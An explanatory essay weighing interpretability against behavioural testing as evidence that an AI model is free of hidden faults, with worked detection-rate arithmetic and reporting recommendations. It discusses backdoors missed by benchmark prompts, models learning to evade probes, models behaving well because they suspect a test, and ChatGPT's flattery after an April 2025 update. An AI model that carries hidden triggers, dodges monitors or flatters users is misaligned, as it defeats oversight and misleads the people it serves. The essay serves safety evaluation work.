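Interpretability inspections and behavioural tests can easily miss the same faults. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* notes that interpretability experiments almost always start with a set of prompts. If researchers use the benchmark's prompts and none contains the trigger for a backdoor, the model behaves well and the backdoor may leave no clear sign in its activations. Researchers are more likely to find faults the benchmark missed if they choose different prompts or steer the model away from treating the prompts as a test.

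An interpretability inspection can also stop being an independent check if developers train on its results. Amodei argues that developers should treat interpretability like a hidden test set, which is a valid measure only as long as nobody trains on it. Training a model against a probe, for example, may only teach the model to avoid detection. Amodei also warns against inspecting the model too often during one training run, because each change developers make in response leaks a little information about the test into the model.

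The 30% in this example is the share of faults that the inspection finds, not the share of the model that it examines. Suppose inspectors examine 30% of a model's components, and a harmful mechanism has three parts in random places. Inspectors have about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of finding the mechanism if they can recognise it from any one part, but only about a 3% chance (0.3³) if they need to see all three. Developers therefore have to measure the detection rate on known faults, because they can't calculate it from coverage alone.

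### Is either approach reliable enough?

Neel Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He now thinks this view unfairly demands more rigour of behavioural tests than of interpretability, whose flaws are just as deep. Interpretability tools miss features, and researchers have no ground truth to measure their progress against. Models may also contain a long tail of messy, half-learned rules alongside their cleaner mechanisms. Nobody knows whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough to rule out deception, and a capable model might learn to make its computation harder to read.

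Nanda expects neither approach to become highly reliable against AI much more capable than people. This expectation is tentative, because large numbers of AI systems doing research might find methods that people would not. High reliability is a demanding standard. To bring a 10% chance of a hidden fault below 0.1%, a developer would need checks that together find more than 99% of faults. If each check finds 60%, that takes six checks that miss faults independently of one another. Six variations on one benchmark would not be independent, and neither would six tools that rely on the same autoencoder.

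The unfairness Nanda describes is clearest in discussions of untested situations, where both kinds of evidence require extrapolation. For situations like those in the test, behavioural evidence has an advantage, because a series of trials without failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate. Inspecting a model's internals provides no comparable bound unless researchers measure how often the inspection finds known faults, and if those faults are behaviours, that measurement is itself a behavioural experiment.

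### When interpretation becomes evaluation

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpreting a model can itself be a way to evaluate it if the interpretation meets three standards. It must be falsifiable by experiment and must predict something new. It must also be reproducible, so that other runs and other inputs reveal the same mechanism.

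Their main example is a model that has to choose a gender for the doctor when it translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. It uses the masculine form, which is a valid translation, so an ordinary accuracy score reveals no problem. Researchers find a neuron that causes the choice. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could be detecting either doctors or men. If it detects doctors, the model is assigning gender by profession, which may be an unwanted bias.

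Sentences about male teachers and female doctors can separate the two readings, because each reading predicts different activity in the neuron. An interpretation that passes this test reveals something about the model that its translation score did not. But researchers still have to write new sentences and run the model on them. Lee and colleagues' proposal is therefore closer to a benchmark with an added internal measurement than to a replacement for benchmarks. They say that benchmarks are informative and that interpretability can extend them.

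They also judge that no common family of methods yet meets all three standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Models that must decide through concepts chosen by experts | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These ratings are a position paper's opinions, not measurements, and they don't cover circuits or natural language autoencoders. They do fit the evidence on sparse autoencoders, whose latents change with the random seed used in training.

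### Should researchers spend the effort elsewhere?

Some sceptics accept that interpretability could help in principle but think other work would help more. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that almost anything people want to do with interpretability is probably easier without it. For instance, small transformers suddenly become able to continue repeated sequences during training. According to the essay, researchers discovered this jump by measuring the models' performance, and interpretability explained it only afterwards. The essay recommends work on adversarial prompts, consistency checks and small-scale demonstrations of deception instead.

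Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from a decade of interpretability "roughly nonexistent". One of their examples is a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, in which researchers needed months of intensive work to find the components behind one task. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would cut the resources for reverse-engineering and instead study patterns across many neurons to detect and steer broad properties such as honesty. That still means examining and changing a model's internals, so they mainly object to explaining models from the smallest parts upwards.

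Potts (2025) answers several such objections in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. One objection is that neural networks are too complex to understand. Potts replies that they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and should be easier to study than living things. Another is that interpretability has produced no practical results, but Potts points out that the discovery of how transformers continue repeated sequences helped researchers design better alternatives to the transformer.

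On safety, however, Potts largely agrees with the sceptics. Most gains so far seem to have come from behavioural evaluation, adjustments to training and sound software design. For example, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 made ChatGPT extremely flattering to its users. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuits or features to find the cause.

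Goodfire, which works on interpretability, uses the same case in *On Optimism for Interpretability* to argue for more interpretability research, since OpenAI's tests before release missed the flattery and users had to report it. The tests did fail, but better behavioural tests might have caught the flattery, and the case provides no evidence that an interpretability tool would have. Because users found the problem, the case supports monitoring behaviour after release more strongly than it supports research on either interpretability or behavioural tests.

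To assess the risk of a particular model in the near term, Potts would rely on large teams of people and AI systems searching for bad behaviour. Potts would still invest in interpretability for the long term, expecting behavioural tests to break down as the stakes rise and scenarios become more adversarial.

Barez and colleagues suggest that funders settle such disputes about money by estimating, before a large investment, how much it would improve safety compared with other uses of the same resources. In the example of the 1,000 models, adding an independent inspection that finds 30% of faults reduces risk as much as improving the behavioural test from 60% to 72%. If improving the test costs less, the developer should do that first. An inspection that finds only faults the test already finds does not reduce risk further, so it is not worth funding for this purpose.

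### A workable division of labour

Barez and colleagues regard interpretability and behavioural evidence as complementary. Odd behaviour gives researchers a reason to look inside a model, and further behavioural tests help show whether they understood what they found. Fazl Barez also worked on the paper by Lee and colleagues, so the two papers do not support this view independently. But evidence from audits favours a similar combination of methods, in which the main method depends on the question.

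| Question | Main evidence | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the agent fail at this task? | A benchmark of the whole agent, with its tools | Probes can pick out transcripts for people to review |
| Why did it fail? | Repeated runs with one thing changed | Internal tools can suggest what to change |
| Does it behave well only because it suspects a test? | Its behaviour after researchers steer it away from that suspicion | Comparison with steering in random directions |
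| Is a known problem occurring in live use? | A probe, followed by a more expensive check | A benchmark that measures how often the probe is wrong |
| Did an edit remove one piece of knowledge and nothing else? | Benchmarks of that knowledge and of unrelated abilities | Internal tools to choose what to edit |
| Does it have an unknown hidden behaviour? | Behavioural and internal searches that use different prompts | Tests of both searches on planted behaviours |

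For example, suppose a developer uses live monitoring on an agent that takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A probe that uses little compute catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, so it passes about 20,000 actions to a stronger model. That model then checks only about 2% of all actions in detail. The other 20 harmful actions never reach it, so improving the stronger model would not help catch them. Sending it a random sample of unflagged actions as well would help the developer estimate how many harmful actions the probe misses.

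Some questions have no behavioural test that gives a clear answer, such as whether a model that did nothing wrong was hiding a motive. Evidence from the model's internals may then be the best available. Developers can reasonably use it to decide where to investigate further, but they have much less reason to end an investigation because of it.

### What a clean inspection should report

Barez and colleagues give the example of a safety team that picks the 1,000 autoencoder features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds that none contributes to deception, and concludes that the model is safer. The team could have missed features that have harmless-sounding labels but still contribute to deception. It should therefore report only that it found no deceptive mechanism among the 1,000 features it picked.

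Barez and colleagues want every such report to state how much of the model or its behaviour the team examined, and with which tools. For a reader to judge how reassuring a clean result is, the report would also need to include:

- the exact version of the model, and whether developers have trained it further since the inspection;
- the problems that the team searched for, and the prompts it used;
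- the layers and components it examined, and how much of the activations its tools failed to reconstruct;
- how often the same procedure found known faults in similar models, and how often it raised false alarms in models without them;
- how many of those known faults the behavioural tests had missed;
- whether anyone used the tools during training, and how often.

The detection rate matters most, and it needs a margin of error. Suppose the procedure found 12 of 40 planted faults and raised no false alarms. Its estimated detection rate is 30%, but with so few faults the true rate could plausibly be from about 18% to 45%. For a model with a 10% prior chance of a fault, a clean result would lower that chance to between about 6% and 8%. Even this range assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones.

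Amodei thought in 2025 that it was too early for laws to require inspections, because nobody knew what such a law should specify. He did support requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. A disclosure with these details would let outsiders calculate how strongly a clean inspection suggests that a model is safe, and notice when a company has reported only that it found nothing.
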